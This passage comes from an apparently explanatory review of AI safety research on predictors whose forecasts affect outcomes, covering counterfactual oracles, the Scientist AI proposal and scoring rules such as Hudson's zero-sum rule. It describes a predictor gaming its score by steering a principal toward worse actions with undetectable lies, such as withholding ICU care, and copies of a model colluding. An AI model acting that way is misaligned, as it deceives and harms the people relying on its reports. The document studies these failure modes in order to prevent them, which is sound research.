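The answers then describe a world without the forecast. Suppose a crowdfunding campaign has a 50% chance of success if nobody sees a forecast. A counterfactual oracle announces 50%, but if backers read this, the chance rises to 56%. Training is also slow and expensive, because the model learns from only a few of its predictions. And if users rephrase a question until they get an answer they can read, that answer may affect the outcome developers use to score the hidden answer.

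Hubinger and colleagues also object that the model may not believe the draw was random. Suppose the number comes up once in a million draws, and the model gives a probability of one in 100,000 that someone has rigged the generator to produce it. When the number does come up, rigging is ten times as likely as chance. If the number comes up once in a hundred draws, chance is a thousand times as likely as rigging, but people must do without one prediction in a hundred. People in the predicted world might also take a very unlikely draw as evidence that they live in a simulation, and change their behaviour.

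This approach can fail when there is a second predictor. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's, so it predicts how the world will respond to the other's prediction. The two predictions are consistent only at a fixed point. If two such oracles forecast the bank run, they could settle on 90%, just as a single ordinary predictor could.

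For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues think it is probably necessary to ask about worlds with no powerful AI systems. Such a world may also be improbable, especially if the prompt describes research so advanced that the model assigns a higher probability to an AI author than to a human one. The answers are also less useful for some purposes. A world without AI could still produce research on AI safety, but not good policies for slowing the development of advanced AI. Developers don't know how to train a model for this case either, because they can't randomly select questions and see how they resolve in a world where nobody can build a predictor.

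Another option is to ask only about the past, which a prediction can't change. Developers could ask about the period between the end of the training data and when the model was built, but this is short. Or they could ask how an earlier period would have gone if certain events had been different. The model may then stick too closely to what it knows happened. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that it may treat its own existence as a fact and steer every predicted history towards its own creation. Similar models are a problem here too, because a model that expects another AI system to give roughly the same answer could choose one that would come true if both gave it.

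These proposals all try to find questions for which influence doesn't matter. The alternative is a *consequence-blind* predictor, which ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* introduced the term. Considering each question separately would achieve part of this, since the predictor would have no reason to distort one answer to get easier questions later. But it could still influence the outcome of the question it is answering. Hubinger and colleagues object that consequence-blindness can't be defined cleanly because a prediction can have influence through too many channels: its readers, other AI systems that anticipate it, and its effect on which questions people ask next. They also know of no training method that reliably makes a model ignore all of these channels.

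### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues try to achieve something similar by restricting how developers train a predictor. Their Scientist AI design has a predictor that estimates the probabilities of statements given a fixed dataset. In *consequence-invariant training*, developers never use the effects of deployed predictions to reward, penalise or select the predictor. They may not even choose between saved versions of the model based on how well their predictions did after deployment, because this could reintroduce the influence term. They may record the effects of past predictions in the dataset for a later training run, but only as evidence about how the world works.

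The rule covers one training process. It doesn't prevent customers from preferring a rival company whose forecasts score better because they influence outcomes.

The predictor can still forecast its own effects. It treats publishing a prediction as an intervention, an action that changes later events but gives it no new evidence about earlier ones. In the bank-run example, it would answer questions of the form "What is the chance of a run if the newspaper prints this number?", each of which has only one correct answer.

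A separate program then chooses what to publish. It looks for a number that would still be correct after publication. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, and if there are none, it can choose a number that would be as close to correct as possible. It also withholds any number that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with publishing nothing. Suppose a run has a 20% chance if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 90% would multiply the odds of a run by 36, while printing 10% would lower them, so the program could choose 10%.

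This makes the choice of fixed point explicit instead of letting a proper score or an arbitrary starting point determine it. But someone still has to decide what counts as harm, a difficult question that Bengio and colleagues leave to the designers.

They also define consequence-invariance mathematically. If future events are relabelled in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, the training process must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. Training therefore can't favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true probability, so the predictor could steer the marker while remaining accurate.

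If left and right are interchangeable, a predictor that is itself consequence-invariant must give opposite forecasts at mirror-image positions. It can't push the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But the symmetry doesn't prevent it from steering towards an outcome that is its own mirror image. For example, it could keep the marker near zero by announcing 75% whenever the marker is left of zero and 25% whenever it is right of zero.

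The safety argument rests on a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

A predictor is dangerous if deploying it with the program that withholds harmful answers would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount. Some share of the randomly initialised predictors with about the same training loss is dangerous, and R is the largest this share gets at any level of loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

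Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for safety. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors could have a common cause, such as a mistaken belief about how vulnerable people respond to flattery that could affect thousands of judgments.

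The value of C is more doubtful. The theorem requires only that C is finite, and if C is larger than 1/R, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. But training doesn't pick at random among predictors with the same loss, and it could favour dangerous ones through some feature that also helps with prediction. Neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

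The argument also assumes that the dataset and prior probabilities aren't rigged to bring about some outcome, and that a predictor with exactly the right probabilities would be safe to deploy. It doesn't cover misuse, or harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues present requirements for a system but have not built one. They have no complete algorithm for the first stage, which must label each item of training data as either an established fact or a particular source's claim.

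## Predictions conditional on actions, and scoring predictors against each other

Policy makers who want a forecast of Covid-19 cases could ask for the chance of many cases if they impose social distancing and the chance if they don't. These *conditional predictions* give the probabilities of the outcomes assuming that someone takes a stated action. In the earlier Covid example, every forecast that gave a single probability was wrong because policy makers reacted to it. But the pair "0% with distancing, 100% without" is correct, because policy makers who read it impose distancing and cases stay low.

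### When conditioning removes the influence

The pair stays correct because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy makers' decision. Given either decision, the chance of many cases does not depend on the forecast.

Boeken and colleagues start from a causal diagram, whose arrows show which variables may affect which others, but not how strongly. They prove that a correct conditional forecast exists for every set of probabilities that fits the diagram if and only if conditioning on the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome (Theorem 1).

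The condition fails if some people stay at home after reading the forecast, whatever the policy makers decide. The chance of many cases without a distancing policy then depends on the forecast again. The forecaster could condition on people's behaviour as well as on the policy, but this soon becomes impractical. In the bank-run example, the forecaster would have to condition on the decisions of thousands of depositors, which almost determine whether there is a run.

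The condition also fails if the action and the outcome have a hidden common cause. Suppose policy makers have hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen, and impose distancing when the forecast and the reports together look bad enough. After an alarming forecast, they act even if the reports are mild. Distancing therefore tends to coincide with a milder outbreak after an alarming forecast than after a reassuring one, so the chance of many cases given distancing depends on the forecast.

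When the condition fails, the diagram alone no longer guarantees that a correct forecast exists. One may still exist, as in the bank run, which has three fixed points.

Conditioning also simplifies retraining. Boeken and colleagues show that if the condition holds and every action always has some chance of happening, one round of retraining is enough to reach a correct model, and further rounds don't change it. This assumes a sufficiently flexible model and enough data on each action.

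### Steering the choice of action

The predictor can still influence which action the principal takes. Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) shows why this matters with an example in which a good outcome has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. The principal takes whichever action looks better and scores only the prediction for that action, since nobody finds out what the other action would have led to.

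If the predictor is honest, the principal takes action 1 and the expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the predictor gives action 1 a 20% chance of success, the principal takes action 2. The predictor's forecast for action 2 is correct, and its expected score rises to −0.562 because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The principal has halved the chance of the good outcome and has no evidence that the predictor lied.

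In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. A predictor that issues a single forecast and maximises its score will report exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care and 90% of them die. Conditional predictions don't fix this by themselves. The predictor can report a 90% risk without extra care and a slightly higher risk with it, so the doctors withhold the care. Its expected logarithmic score is then −0.325, compared with −0.500 if it reports both risks accurately and the patients get the care.

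Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single predictor if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule would give the same scores if someone swapped the labels "survives" and "dies". An asymmetric rule could reward the predictor for good outcomes, but the principal would first have to specify how good each outcome is.

### Randomising, or paying by results

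One solution is for the principal to choose partly at random. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proposed dividing the score by the probability with which the principal took the action. If the principal takes action 2 with a probability of 10%, the predictor's score for it is multiplied by ten.

On average, the division cancels the probabilities of choosing each action, so the predictor's expected score is the sum of its expected scores for the two actions. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest predictor expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever action the principal favours. Reporting 20% for action 1 lowers this to −1.479, so the predictor no longer gains by lying.

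Chen and colleagues prove that an honest report is uniquely best only if every action always has some chance of being chosen. The less likely an action is, the larger the payment it may trigger, without limit as its probability approaches zero. The principal must also be willing to carry out a bad choice. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager choosing between two software developers won't credibly commit to sometimes hiring the slower one. In the intensive care example, doctors would have to withhold care from some patients at random. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way takes enormous amounts of data if bad actions are very rare.

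The other solution is to pay the predictor according to how well things go for the principal. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) compares this to giving a consultant shares in the firm. If the good outcome is worth 1, a predictor with one share expects 0.50 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2, so it recommends action 1. The principal can also sell shares at rising prices. The predictor buys until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, which reveals its estimate of the project's expected value.

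But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule that always gives the predictor a reason to recommend the best action can't also strictly reward honesty about anything else in the outcome distribution, such as the chance of a particular disaster. An extra reward for accuracy would sometimes lead the predictor to recommend a more predictable action instead of the best one. For example, if the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast scores only 0.1 under the quadratic score, while an honest forecast for an action certain to lead to one particular bad outcome scores 1.

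Rewarding the predictor based on outcomes also requires the principal to assign a value to every outcome in advance. If the principal instead reports their satisfaction afterwards, the predictor gains from anything that raises the reported satisfaction, including changes to the principal's values or ability to report them.

### Subtracting a rival's score

Hudson's solution uses two or more predictors. Each predictor's reward is its proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. For each action, the principal believes whichever prediction is most favourable, then takes the action that looks best.

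The table applies this to Othman and Sandholm's example. There are two predictors, and the second always reports honestly.

| First predictor's report | Action taken | First predictor's score | Rival's score | First predictor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 50% for action 1, 25% for action 2 | 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Understates action 1 at 20% | 1 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| Overstates action 2 at 60% | 2 | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

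In the second row, the lie fails because the principal believes the rival's 50%, and the first predictor is then scored on its 20%. In the third row, the lie succeeds in getting action 2 chosen, but the easier-to-predict outcome raises the rival's score too, so subtracting the rival's score cancels that gain and leaves only the error.

The rule also gives each predictor a reason to abandon a shared lie. If both understate action 1 at 20%, the principal takes action 2 and both receive 0. If either switches to an honest 50%, the principal takes action 1, and the honest predictor gains 0.223 while the other loses the same amount. If both overstate action 2 at 60%, either can gain 0.253 by switching to an honest 25%, because the principal still takes action 2 based on the other's 60%.

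Hudson's main theorem generalises this to any number of actions and outcomes and to two or more predictors. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor could do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and all the predictors are honest about that action. There is also an equilibrium in which they are honest about every action.

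Predictions for the other actions can be somewhat wrong, since nobody scores them, but large errors are risky. If one predictor puts action 2 at 5%, the other can report 51% and get that action chosen. Both forecasts are then wrong, but the 5% forecast scores worse, so the predictor that reported 51% gains 0.084 on average.

Other decision rules work too. With two predictors, the principal can average the predictions instead of believing the more favourable one, if the principal's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition from decision theory. The principal can also pick a predictor at random and act on its predictions. To get honest predictions for several actions, the principal can randomise among the actions they would be willing to take if they knew the true probabilities. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the principal to take a disastrous action.

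By a further theorem, a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this result for every possible set of preferences only if it has Hudson's zero-sum form, possibly with an added term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Developers are therefore unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

Descriptions of actions also need enough detail. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for predictions about several restaurants but not about particular dishes, so the predictor could still influence what the diner orders. Listing every dish at every restaurant produces many actions, but the principal can search them by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other. For 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons. One comparison is enough if the principal asks a separate predictor which action they will end up choosing and compares that action with all the rest.

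### Unequal information and collusion

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. Without this assumption, an honest rival's score doesn't fully cancel the gain from steering. If the rival believes that action 2 has a 5% chance of success, the better-informed predictor can again report 51% and gain 0.084, but now the rival has no reason to correct its own report, so the principal takes the worse action.

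Decision markets have a similar weakness. Experts in these markets take turns revising a shared forecast, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't change B's forecast. The expert can instead get A hired by pushing the forecast for B below 70%, and collect the reward for correcting the forecast for A.

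Hudson considers unequal information less worrying when both predictors are part of one model, but sharing a model makes collusion easier. The proof assumes that each predictor treats the other's report as fixed, so it can gain by abandoning a shared lie. Two copies of a model might instead expect to give the same report as each other, whatever they decide. They would then always score 0, so the scoring would give them no reason to be honest. If they also cared about the outcome, that preference could determine what they reported.

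Collusion for higher scores is a smaller problem. The rewards sum to zero, so the predictors can't all gain by agreeing to lie. A group of liars also can't gain at the expense of a fully informed, honest outsider, because the outsider's expected score is at least as high as everyone else's whichever action the principal takes.

Cooperation between predictors can even help when the principal averages their reports. With three or more predictors, a single honest one may be unable to raise the average enough for the principal to choose an action that the others underrate. The preprint of Hudson's paper shows that averaging works for any number of predictors if they can form coalitions, because all but one of them can act together to expose an error.

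### Hudson's simulations

Hudson tested the rule in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated principal with random preferences was more likely to choose actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred, but every action had some chance of being chosen.

The training deliberately included the effect of each prediction on the principal's choice, so an ordinary accuracy score rewarded steering that choice. Hudson compared this score with two versions of the zero-sum score. One scored the model against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different predictions from the same model.

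Without the zero-sum score, the model became the most accurate about the actions the principal took. Its accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, the principal's results and the model's accuracy across all actions kept improving. These differences were statistically significant.

Steering also reinforced itself. The worse the model predicted an action's outcome, the more it gained by steering the principal away from that action, and the less it gained by learning to predict the outcome accurately.

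In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Scoring them against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the influence of predictions from the training gradient. This makes sense because two identical predictions always get the same score, whatever the action. The dropout version removed steering faster and left the principal better off than the gradient change did, though its advantage over the identical-copy version wasn't statistically significant. Changing the scoring rule, the decision rule or the number of predictors made no major difference.

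These experiments show that gradient training on the zero-sum score works in a small, artificial setting. They don't test a model that reasons about its rival or has learned to collude. Dropout also probably creates smaller disagreements between predictors than different sources of information would.

### When the reaction to a forecast is unknown

So far, the principal has followed a known rule and taken the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues instead let people react to conditional predictions in any way. They prove that no ordinary scoring rule then guarantees honesty, even about the action that people take. Their impossibility theorem covers any score under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easily predicted outcome can beat a perfect forecast of a hard-to-predict one, including the quadratic and logarithmic scores.

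Suppose again that success has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. This time, the principal takes action 2 only if the forecast is at most 40% for action 1 and at least 40% for action 2. If the predictor reports honestly, the principal takes action 1 and the predictor's expected quadratic score is 0.50. If it reports 40% for both, the principal takes action 2 and the expected score rises to 0.58, even though the forecast for action 2 is 15 points too high. Choosing at random some of the time doesn't remove this incentive unless the score also corrects for how likely each action was to be chosen. For example, if the principal picks an action by coin toss a third of the time, the predictor still expects 0.56 from the false report, compared with 0.52 from an honest one.

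Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is for a principal who takes the action that looks best and can put a value on each outcome. The predictor receives the value of the outcome plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference in expected value between any two actions. In Othman and Sandholm's example, this difference is 0.25, so a bonus of up to 0.2 is safe. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − squared error), the predictor earns 0.65 on average if it is honest and 0.41 if it steers the principal towards action 2. If it overstates action 1's probability as 80%, the principal still chooses action 1, but the predictor earns only 0.63.

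This gets honest probabilities for the chosen action, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem rules out in general. It is possible here because Boeken and colleagues assume a known minimum gap in value between the actions. If two actions are almost equally good, the bonus can favour the more predictable one.

The second solution, which doesn't require the principal to value outcomes, penalises only the *divergence*. Under the quadratic score, this is the squared gap between the forecast and the probabilities that result from it. The penalty leaves out the part of the score that depends on how predictable the outcome is. Hudson's rule removes that part by subtracting a rival's score, while Boeken and colleagues estimate it from repeated outcomes.

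If the principal has observed an action n times and the good outcome occurred in a share m of them, the estimated penalty for a forecast f is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

Two observations are enough for the estimated penalty to be right on average. Suppose the true chance is 50%. An honest forecast of 50% has an estimated penalty of −0.25 when the two outcomes differ and +0.25 when they match. Each case happens half the time, so the average is zero, as it should be. For a forecast of 40%, the average is 0.01, which is the square of the ten-point error.

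The outcomes must all follow the same forecast, and there must be at least two for every action. A hospital that treats many similar patients could collect such data, but a newspaper forecasting a run on a particular bank could not, because it sees only one outcome after each forecast.

The divergence penalty also works for unconditional forecasts if a fixed point exists. In the crowdfunding example, only a forecast of 60% would have an expected penalty of zero, but the developer would need several similar campaigns with the same published forecast.

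The penalty removes the reward for steering but doesn't make steering worse than honesty. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a predictor that gives a falsely low 20% for action 1 and so gets action 2 chosen has an expected penalty of zero, the same as an honest predictor. Honesty about both actions is the only best report if each action always has some chance of being chosen, which again requires randomising.
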